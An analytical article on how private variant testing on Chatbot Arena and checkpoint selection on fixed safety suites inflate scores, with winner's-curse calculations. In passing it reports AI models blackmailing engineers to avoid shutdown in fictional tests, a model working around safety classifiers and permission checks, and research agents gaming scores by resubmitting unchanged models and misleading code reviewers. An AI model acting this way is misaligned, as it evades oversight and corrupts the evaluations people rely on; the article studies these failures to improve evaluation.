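Meta's private variants appeared on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a provider with 27 private variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

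These counts are approximate. Another 14 private models never gave an answer that identified their maker, and such answers can be wrong. For example, several routers that LMArena itself was testing gave ChatGPT as their identity. Most of the 27 Meta variants named Meta or its Llama models many times, but two did so only once. The three months included Meta's launch, so companies that released models at other times may have tested more variants than the table shows.

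The number of variants doesn't show how a company used them. Meta was preparing more than one Llama 4 model, so the 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same release. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not check whether Meta released the highest-scoring variant.

Singh and colleagues see indirect signs that other companies had been doing the same for longer. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. They think it unlikely that a company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several variants at once. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from the dates how many variants there were or how the companies chose between them.

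### The researchers' own stake

Eight of the study's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes with the companies in the table. They disclose that Cohere had submitted several models to the Arena and that this experience led to the study. In 2024 they noticed that Cohere's Aya Expanse model was appearing in fewer battles than proprietary models, and asked the organisers about the difference. Several of their recommendations, such as showing models at more equal rates, would help Cohere.

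Cohere also tested private variants. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had not done so before their study, and that its variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiments. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the site had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including vision models, and that this was two to three times as many as laboratories such as xAI and OpenAI had tested.

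LMArena also has a stake, because its ranking is valuable only if people trust it, and LMArena depends on companies to supply the models. These competing interests are a reason to check each claim separately. Most of the claims can be checked because the statistics are simple.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The dispute followed a public embarrassment for both Meta and the Arena. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick could beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Meta's announcement also gave an Arena score of 1417, but that score was for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the version people could download.

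In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to update its rules, added the downloadable version to the Arena, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

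The standard version did much worse, ranking 32nd on 12 April, though the differences in score between models are often small (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmarks. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports.

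The score misled people mainly because it belonged to the experimental version, which they could not get. This mattered more than luck in the voting. The experimental version may well have deserved its score, since many voters preferred its answers. More votes would not have corrected the problem, because voters would still have been judging that version.

### May every company test in private?

Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that only some providers knew about. LMArena replies that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes if the site has room. It says larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

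The reply partly concedes the point about disclosure by promising that a future version of the policy will "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing rules were not explicit. An undated version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contains such a sentence. A small laboratory that read only the earlier rules might not have known that it could ask to test several variants.

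The Arena could treat companies equally and still publish inaccurate scores. If every company tested ten variants, the ranking might be fairer, but the published scores would still be too high on average. Allowing every company to test variants also doesn't give them all the same advantage, because a laboratory needs money and staff to produce ten good ones.

### Does it help that only the released model gets a public score?

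LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models. Under this policy, a company can't advertise a private variant's score without releasing that variant. The experimental Maverick shows that the Arena did not always enforce the policy in 2025.

The rule doesn't reduce the winner's curse, because the company can still choose which model to release by its score. If the company tested ten variants, readers could tell from the other nine scores how much selection had taken place, but those scores remain private.

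### Identical and differing checkpoints

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

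LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues left out the confidence intervals it had sent them. It gives the scores of the identical copies as 1069 ± 27 and 1054, the latter with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more about a third of the time.

LMArena is right that the gap is ordinary noise, but this does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Here it would have gained about 8 points over the average of the two copies and moved up the ranking without improving the model.

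The 38-point gap between the Aya-Vision-32B variants is harder to explain by chance. If their margins were similar, the gap would be a little over two standard errors. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of the variants' scores, and one pair is weak evidence of how much a company's variants usually differ.

### How much luck can add

The noise in a score depends mainly on the number of votes. Suppose that a variant plays n battles against opponents exactly as strong as itself, that the opponents' strengths are already known, and that there are no ties. The standard error of its win rate is then 50/√n percentage points. Near a win rate of 50%, each extra percentage point is worth about 7 points of score, so

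standard error of the score ≈ 347 / √n.

Singh and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix. It gives a standard error of 7.8 points for 2,000 votes, the number after which LMArena used to announce the score of a model it had tested before release. For identical variants, the winner's curse formula multiplies this error by E_k, the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With ten such variants, the best score is expected to exceed their true score by 1.54 × 7.8, or about 12 points.

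LMArena's main answer is that the released model goes on collecting votes from new users. These votes played no part in choosing the model, so they are not biased. If the Arena pools old and new votes,

remaining excess = original excess × old votes / (old votes + new votes).

The table gives the expected excess for identical variants that each received 2,000 votes before the company chose between them. After 2,000 new votes, half of the 12-point excess remains.

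| Variants tested | At release (points) | After 2,000 new votes (points) | After 18,000 new votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

The excess from selection shrinks faster than sampling error as votes accumulate. With ten times as many votes, the excess falls to a tenth of its size, but the standard error falls only to about a third. LMArena is therefore right that fresh votes eventually remove this bias. Dropping the old votes would remove it at once, but the new score would again have a standard error of 7.8 points until more votes arrived.

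A lucky excess of 12 points can move a model up several places at launch, when companies announce their scores and most people look at the rankings. Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them. Yet few users would notice a 12-point difference, which raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.7%.

The two sides' estimates for identical variants are fairly close. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, LMArena's simulation, based on real Arena data, gives an excess of about 11 points. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 using √(2 ln k), an upper limit on the expected maximum. The exact expected maximum gives 14.3. Ties could account for most of the remaining difference. If 30% of battles ended in a tie and each tie counted as half a win, the figure would fall to about 12.

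The other assumptions matter less. If a variant wins 70% of its battles because its opponents are weaker, its standard error at 2,000 votes rises from 7.8 points to 8.5. Uncertainty about the opponents' strengths also adds error to each score. But if the variants face the same opponents, they share much of this error, so it has little effect on which variant scores highest.

### The simulation of 100 points

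Singh and colleagues also reported a much larger effect, which drew the strongest objections. They simulated a company whose variants have different true scores, taken from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. They sampled 1 to 50 variants, recorded the highest score, and repeated this 100 times for each number of variants. With ten variants, the highest score was about 100 points above the average.

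The result depends almost entirely on the spread of the true scores, which the main text doesn't give. For the best of ten draws to be 100 points above the mean, the standard deviation must be about 65 points. An appendix to the revised paper describes the same simulation's result as a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which would need a standard deviation of only about 27. The paper gives no evidence that real variants differ by either amount.

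LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this objection and a more fundamental one, that the simulation mixes up two effects. One is luck, which disappears as votes accumulate. The other is that the company has found a better model, and the note argues that helping people find the best model is one purpose of a benchmark.

The winner's curse formula can separate the two. Let τ be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores and σ the standard error of each measured score. The winner's measured score exceeds the average variant's true score by

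√(τ² + σ²) · E_k

on average. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. For ten variants with 2,000 votes each, the gains are as follows.

| Spread of true scores, τ (points) | Total gain (points) | Real difference (points) | Luck (points) | Luck left after 2,000 new votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
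| 65 | 100.7 | 99.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

If the variants differ enough to produce a 100-point gain, almost all of that gain is real, and the winning variant would keep scoring about that well however many new people voted. The larger the advantage from private testing, the smaller the share that is due to luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that it doesn't vanish with more votes. But only the part due to luck is adaptive overfitting, because the rest is reflected in the released model's population score.

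The argument that private testing is unfair remains. In another simulation, one company's models are slightly weaker on average than a competitor's, but it tests several and publishes the best. The competitor submits a single model and ranks lower. The leaderboard then ranks the two released models correctly but is misleading about which company generally builds better ones. With the same amount of testing, the competitor might also have found a better variant.

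### Better for whom?

If two variants really differ on Chatbot Arena, visitors prefer one variant's answers more often than the other's. The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that if private tests help companies adapt models to "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

The argument is reasonable to the extent that visitors' preferences match what other users need, but Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they always do. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents, and software developers are overrepresented among its visitors. One published set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

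Voters may also reward style. The experimental Maverick's long answers and emoticons suggest that Meta had adapted it to what voters like, though no one can tell from the published battles how much of its score came from style. New votes on the same site would not reveal this problem, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. The problem is one of construct validity rather than selection luck, so researchers would have to test for it by comparing the variants on other tasks or with other people.

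### Training on Arena data

A company that runs its own model in a private test receives visitors' prompts as well as a score, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. Singh and colleagues report that running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. One of Google's private variants appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the researchers' script recorded on a single day.

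Companies can use these prompts to train later models. This differs from choosing among finished variants, but it may also raise scores. Old prompts are more useful for training because some of them reappear. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate the benefit, they trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and everything else stayed the same. They then compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

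| Arena share of training data (%) | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed, so the extra skill was specific to prompts and answers like those on the Arena. The study's headline 112% gain is the relative rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%.

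LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not measure a gain on Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, because the rise would be worth about 200 points on the Bradley–Terry scale only if human voters judged the three copies as GPT-4o did, which the experiment did not test. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings closely match Arena rankings across existing models. That doesn't guarantee a match for a model trained on Arena conversations, which might have learned features that the AI judge rewards more than people do.

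The experiment makes it plausible that access to the data helps. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and puts their share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The 8.8% covers only models with fully open licences, and adding the study's estimate for the other downloadable models brings it to nearly 39%.

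A gain from training on Arena data would also persist in new votes. It resembles the benefit of studying past exam papers more than the winner's curse, because the model has become better at what Arena visitors ask for. It would count as contamination where the same prompts return in later battles.

### How the rules have changed

In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The threshold made little statistical sense, because the score inflation expected from chance rises only from 12.0 points with ten variants to 12.3 with eleven. Even with five identical variants, the best score would be inflated by 9 points on average.

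LMArena (2025) dropped the threshold in the policy it published on 8 September. The Arena now marks a score as preliminary whenever it includes votes from before the model's release, however many variants the company tested. The label stays until the model has received "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many that is or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. If they do, some of the luck will remain in the score after the label is removed.

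The same policy lets the Arena list a score after as few as 1,000 votes, although the Arena says most models receive more. If ten identical variants each receive 1,000 votes, the highest of their scores will exceed their true score by about 17 points on average.

A version dated 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A company may have a score on the leaderboard before the model's general release, but it must meet several conditions:

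- It must announce publicly that the model will be generally available within two weeks of the score's release.
- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It must give the Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, the Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it completes a new evaluation. Once the Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can pause the test, and the Arena will publish the score. A company can therefore no longer withdraw a public model because its early results look poor.

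The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules but drops a sentence that let companies choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a public model on the Arena. A special system prompt can change a model's style without changing the model itself, so this was another way the tested version could differ from the one people use.

Private testing continues much as before. Companies may test multiple variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants each provider can test at once, for example to three. The current policy contains neither rule. It also doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a company tested, so readers cannot calculate how much luck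 is likely to have raised a model's launch score.

Pre-release testing has also become part of Arena's business. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a profile written for investors, reports that Arena's paid product uses the same community voting as the public ranking, and that the company has run more than 300 pre-release tests. The profile argues that Arena has a strong commercial reason to stay neutral, because labs would stop valuing a ranking they suspected of favouring paying customers. It gives no evidence that payment changes a model's score. But even if Arena treats every variant the same way, a customer that can afford to test more variants has more chances of getting a lucky score and of finding a variant that voters really prefer.

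## Choosing checkpoints by a fixed safety suite

Each private variant on Chatbot Arena at least gets new prompts and new votes. Developers who choose among checkpoints for safety may run the same tests on every one. A safety suite is a fixed set of tests for harmful or unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a crime, lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Developers can use it in a loop:

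1. Train the model and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Run the suite on each checkpoint.
3. If the failure rate is too high, change the training recipe or go back to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Repeat until a checkpoint does well enough to release.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version of this loop as standard practice at Anthropic. The company forms a hypothesis about what causes a failure, tests it with experiments, and tries solutions until one also works on a held-out evaluation. It then applies that solution to a large training run and watches for side effects.

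Such a loop can make a model much safer. But each run of the suite is a query, and a low failure rate at the end can have several explanations.

### Why a checkpoint can pass

The checkpoint with the best score on a fixed safety suite may have done well partly by luck. This is more likely when there are many checkpoints to choose from, an effect known as the winner's curse. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts of the same kind would show whether its score was inflated.

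The checkpoint may instead be safe on the suite's kind of case and unsafe elsewhere. Suppose the suite consists of harmful questions typed by a user. Some checkpoints may refuse those questions but carry out the same request when it comes up halfway through a long task with software tools. They would pass the suite just as checkpoints that are safe in both settings do. New typed questions would not help, because these checkpoints refuse them too. The developer needs a held-out audit, a test of behaviour that played no part in training or in choosing the model. It has to include other kinds of case.

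Checkpoints can differ in this way even if their safety training was the same. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents the developers used earlier in training.

Developers can also train the model on cases that resemble those in the suite. This isn't strictly contamination, since the test items themselves can stay out of the training data. The training changes the model's behaviour on that kind of case, so the model will also do well on new prompts of the same kind. But it makes the suite less useful as a warning, because a failure that may have pointed to a wider problem can disappear while the problem remains.

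### A perfect score on 200 prompts

Luck matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the suite has 200 prompts, and a checkpoint would fail on 2% of unlimited new prompts of the same kind. On average it fails on four of the 200. The chance that it fails on none is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.0176,

or 1.8%. If the developer had settled on this checkpoint in advance, a perfect score would be good evidence that its failure rate was below 2%.

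Now let the developer run the suite on 40 checkpoints, all of them with a true failure rate of 2%, and assume that their results are independent. The chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

1 − (1 − 0.0176)^40 ≈ 0.51.

About half the time, then, the developer could release a checkpoint with no recorded failures that is no safer than the other 39.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score. For one checkpoint chosen in advance, the 95% limit is the failure rate p at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

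(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%.

For a checkpoint picked from 40, the limit is the rate at which at least one perfect score among 40 would have a 5% chance:

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^200)^40 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.3%.

| Checkpoints tested | Chance of at least one perfect score if all fail 2% of the time (%) | 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 16 | 2.6 |
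| 40 | 51 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 83 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100 | 4.8 |

With k checkpoints and n prompts, the limit is roughly ln(k/0.05)/n. It again grows only logarithmically with the number of checkpoints, so the developer could bring it back to 1.5% for 40 checkpoints with about 445 prompts. On the original suite, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would give a much looser margin of 13.6 points, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for failure rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

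Even if one of the 40 checkpoints is much safer than the rest, the developer may still choose a less safe one. Suppose one checkpoint fails 0.1% of the time and the other 39 fail 2% of the time. The safer one gets a perfect score 82% of the time, but others may get one too. If the developer picks at random among the perfect scores, it will choose one of the 2% checkpoints about 32% of the time.

### How much the suite reveals

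The 3.3% limit assumes that the developer would have trained the same 40 checkpoints whatever the suite showed. In the loop, earlier results influence later checkpoints, but the limit still holds if the developer learns very little from the suite. Suppose software reports only whether each checkpoint gets a perfect score, and the developer stops at the first one that does. Every report before that is the same, so the feedback could have led to only one sequence of checkpoints. The union bound covers that sequence, as it does for SparseValidate.

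But a developer who wants to repair a model will want to see the failures. If a checkpoint fails on four of the 200 prompts and the developer adds training examples that closely resemble those four, the next checkpoint may pass all 200 and still fail on nearly 2% of new prompts. A limit based only on the number of checkpoints doesn't cover this case.

### When checkpoints fail together

Checkpoints from the same training run often have the same weak spots. In the extreme case, if all 40 failed on exactly the same prompts, testing them all would be the same as testing one. The chance of a misleading perfect score would then be 1.8% instead of 51%.

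In an intermediate case, every checkpoint fails on the same 1% of possible prompts, and each also fails on another 1% of its own. At least one of the 40 gets a perfect score about 13% of the time. A perfect score is possible only if the suite contains none of the shared weak spots, which has a 13% chance. In that case, about five of the 40 get perfect scores on average. Those scores all depend on the same gap in the suite, so they don't confirm one another, though they may appear to.

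The 3.3% limit holds however the results are correlated, because the union bound does not require independence. To justify a lower limit, a developer would have to show how strongly the results are correlated, which is difficult if failures are rare.

Even identical checkpoints can have independent results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. If a model has a 2% chance of failing each prompt every time it answers, running the suite 40 times on one checkpoint gives the same 51% chance of at least one perfect score as running it once on each of 40 different checkpoints.

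### Real differences between checkpoints

Luck affects the choice less if the checkpoints really differ in safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured such differences among twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. They used two fixed benchmarks of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and an AI judge decided whether each final answer gave harmful help.

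OLMo 3 has an Instruct branch and a Think branch, which reasons at length before answering. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe on AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
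| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The final Instruct checkpoint was less safe than the earlier one on both SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. If a developer chose the earlier checkpoint based on SORRY-Bench, the AILuminate results would support that choice. In the Think branch, the final checkpoint was safer than the earlier one on SORRY-Bench but less safe on AILuminate, so the choice depends on which benchmark the developer uses.

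The two benchmarks are also similar. Agreement between them makes luck a less likely explanation, but it provides little evidence about how the checkpoints behave when nobody makes a harmful request.

### What Anthropic discloses about its snapshots

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this was also the first model family that the company assessed in this way during training, while it could still change the model. The assessment revealed several problems, including a tendency to blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

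Outside testers examined an early snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint) of Claude Opus 4 that was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from its operator. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the final model. The testers' results came from a model that nobody was going to release, which is the opposite of the usual problem with reuse. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several without safeguards, and the final release candidate.

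Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Outside evaluators test different iterations, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not.

Reporting results for the final snapshot ensures that they describe the model people will use, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection. Publishing only the released model's score on Chatbot Arena doesn't remove it either.

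The introduction to the card doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the final snapshots. A limited search, mostly of Anthropic's documents, didn't find how many snapshots went through the alignment tests before a release, or which tests guided the choice and which the company kept apart from it. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate an upper limit like the ones above or tell which results come from a true held-out audit. A log of every use of the suite would supply most of it.

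According to the card, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. So Anthropic didn't keep changing the model until it scored better than its predecessors on every measure, though selection may still have improved the figures.

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which is much larger than 200 prompts. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, it runs 2,300 sessions for each model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. An AI investigator conducts each conversation, so the wording changes between sessions, but the scenarios can still favour a particular snapshot by chance. Separate scores for each behaviour also give developers more to respond to than one overall score would, as with leaderboards that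 report several criteria.

Even an audit of this size can miss very rare failures. While monitoring Mythos 5.1's use inside the company, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a failure occurs in 0.01% of trials, a suite of 200 prompts will miss it 98% of the time, and 2,300 independent sessions will miss it 79% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 trials. An audit has better odds if its scenarios elicit the failure more often than ordinary work does.

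### Automated searches against ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran the loop with AI agents in place of human developers. They recorded every attempt and gave each test a definite role.

The experiments addressed ten failures separately: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, received its scores, and repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The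 five agents could see one another's results.

| Test | What the agents learned | What the researchers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | Their names and scores, but not the test items | Ranking the methods |
| Three capability benchmarks | Whether the model passed | Rejecting methods that did too much damage |
| One held-out safety benchmark | No results | Choosing among the top methods for further tests |
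| Petri audit | No results | Testing the chosen method |

The capability benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions). Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge then scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

The agents tried to raise a single number. For each safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

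closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A method that raises a score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages across the benchmarks, which penalizes neglect of any one of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%.

The searches succeeded by this measure for all ten failures. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. In the Petri audits, models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

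These checks rule out pure luck, because a method that had only been lucky on the original benchmarks would not be expected to help elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which top method to test further, so they call it a validation set and treat Petri as the real test.

### How much of the best score is luck

Each search scored roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best makes the result too high. The winner's curse formula gives a rough estimate of the excess. Suppose four benchmarks have 200 items each, about the average size in the study, and scores rise from 50% to 75%. If all 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the best would appear to close about 8 percentage points more of the gap than it really did. The methods actually differed a great deal, so the true excess is probably smaller.

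An excess of that size could not explain the 82% reported for deception. It might explain much of the 26% for sycophancy, because a geometric mean magnifies the effect of luck on the weakest benchmark. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% and 33% of the gap on two of its three benchmarks, which implies about 8% on the third. If the true figure for the third were 3%, the overall result would fall from 26% to 19%.

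For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower in the ranking, with 100 Petri conversations for each.

| Method's place in the ranking | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than one near the middle. The lowest-ranked deception method had improved slightly on the benchmarks, but in the audit it was less safe than the untrained model.

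Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may produce only limited general improvement, that small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly for the experiment to detect. Luck near the top of the ranking would produce the same pattern. With only four methods for each of two failures, the data can't separate these explanations. The data do suggest that a varied suite is more reliable for rejecting poor recipes than for choosing between two good ones.

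A model with a higher benchmark score can even behave worse in an audit. In an extra run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that a judge considered novel. The best resulting model scored higher on the benchmarks than the original winner, but it did worse under Petri and was only slightly safer than the untrained model.

### Running the same model again

Some of the agents deliberately tried to benefit from luck. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer who approved their code.

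Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its ranking, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating attempts from their reported results. They caution that the monitor might have missed cheating by a model that did more to hide it.

Banning resubmission removes only the most obvious form of this luck. An agent that makes 20 trivial changes to a model gets nearly the same benefit as one that submits the same model 20 times, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The 8-point estimate above assumes no cheating.

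### Safety limits that the best methods only just meet

Developers often try to improve one score while keeping the model within set limits. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if a capability score fell clearly below the untrained model's. Each capability benchmark had only 200 or 300 items, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the difference was clear.

Scores on IFEval fell for all ten chosen methods. For five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which was much of the drop allowed, but none fell far enough to be rejected. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, and the comparisons were independent, the probability of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. A test that judges each model separately can therefore miss a loss that is clear when the models are considered together.

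The same thing happened in two week-long searches on larger models, in which the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Here Chen and colleagues also rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than before. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the winner met this limit by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and every rejected model with a higher safety score had broken it. When a developer picks the best of many models that are close to a limit, the winner's measurement is likely to have fallen within the limit by chance. Chen and colleagues say that the verdict on the 72-billion-parameter winner carries real measurement noise.

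### One benchmark is not enough

The clearest failures in the study came from searches that used a single benchmark. In one such search, on prompt injection, a team of agents found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap on its benchmark. The main study had two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and did worse than the untrained model on the other, by 11.9% of the gap.

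Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark, and together the teams trained and scored 453 methods. Every team made progress on its own benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three other benchmarks about refusing harmful requests, the average change was within 3 percentage points of zero for every team.

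The agents most likely found a way to be safe on one kind of case. A gain of 70.9% is too large to be luck, and the agents never saw the test items, so they can't have copied the answers. New items from the same benchmark would have given almost the same high score, so a developer who used only such items to check for overfitting would have found little wrong.

An easy solution to just one benchmark was much less rewarding when the researchers used several. They could not tell in advance which combination would be varied enough, and they advise using as many benchmarks as possible.

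### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues studied a similar problem in Anthropic's models. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of tests, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

They first generated thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained the model on responses that did not take the unethical option.

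| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Failure rate on the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22 |
| Test-like scenarios with acceptable behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 | 3 |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows are equally good on these tests. But Anthropic reports that the models trained on test-like scenarios did not improve on a separate, broader alignment assessment. Models trained on the advice data did improve on it, even though that dataset was far smaller and looked much less like the tests. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma, and the model explains what the user should do and why.

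The model had become safer in dilemmas of that kind, and testing it on new ones would probably have confirmed this. Nothing suggests that the fall from 22% to 1% was luck. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.
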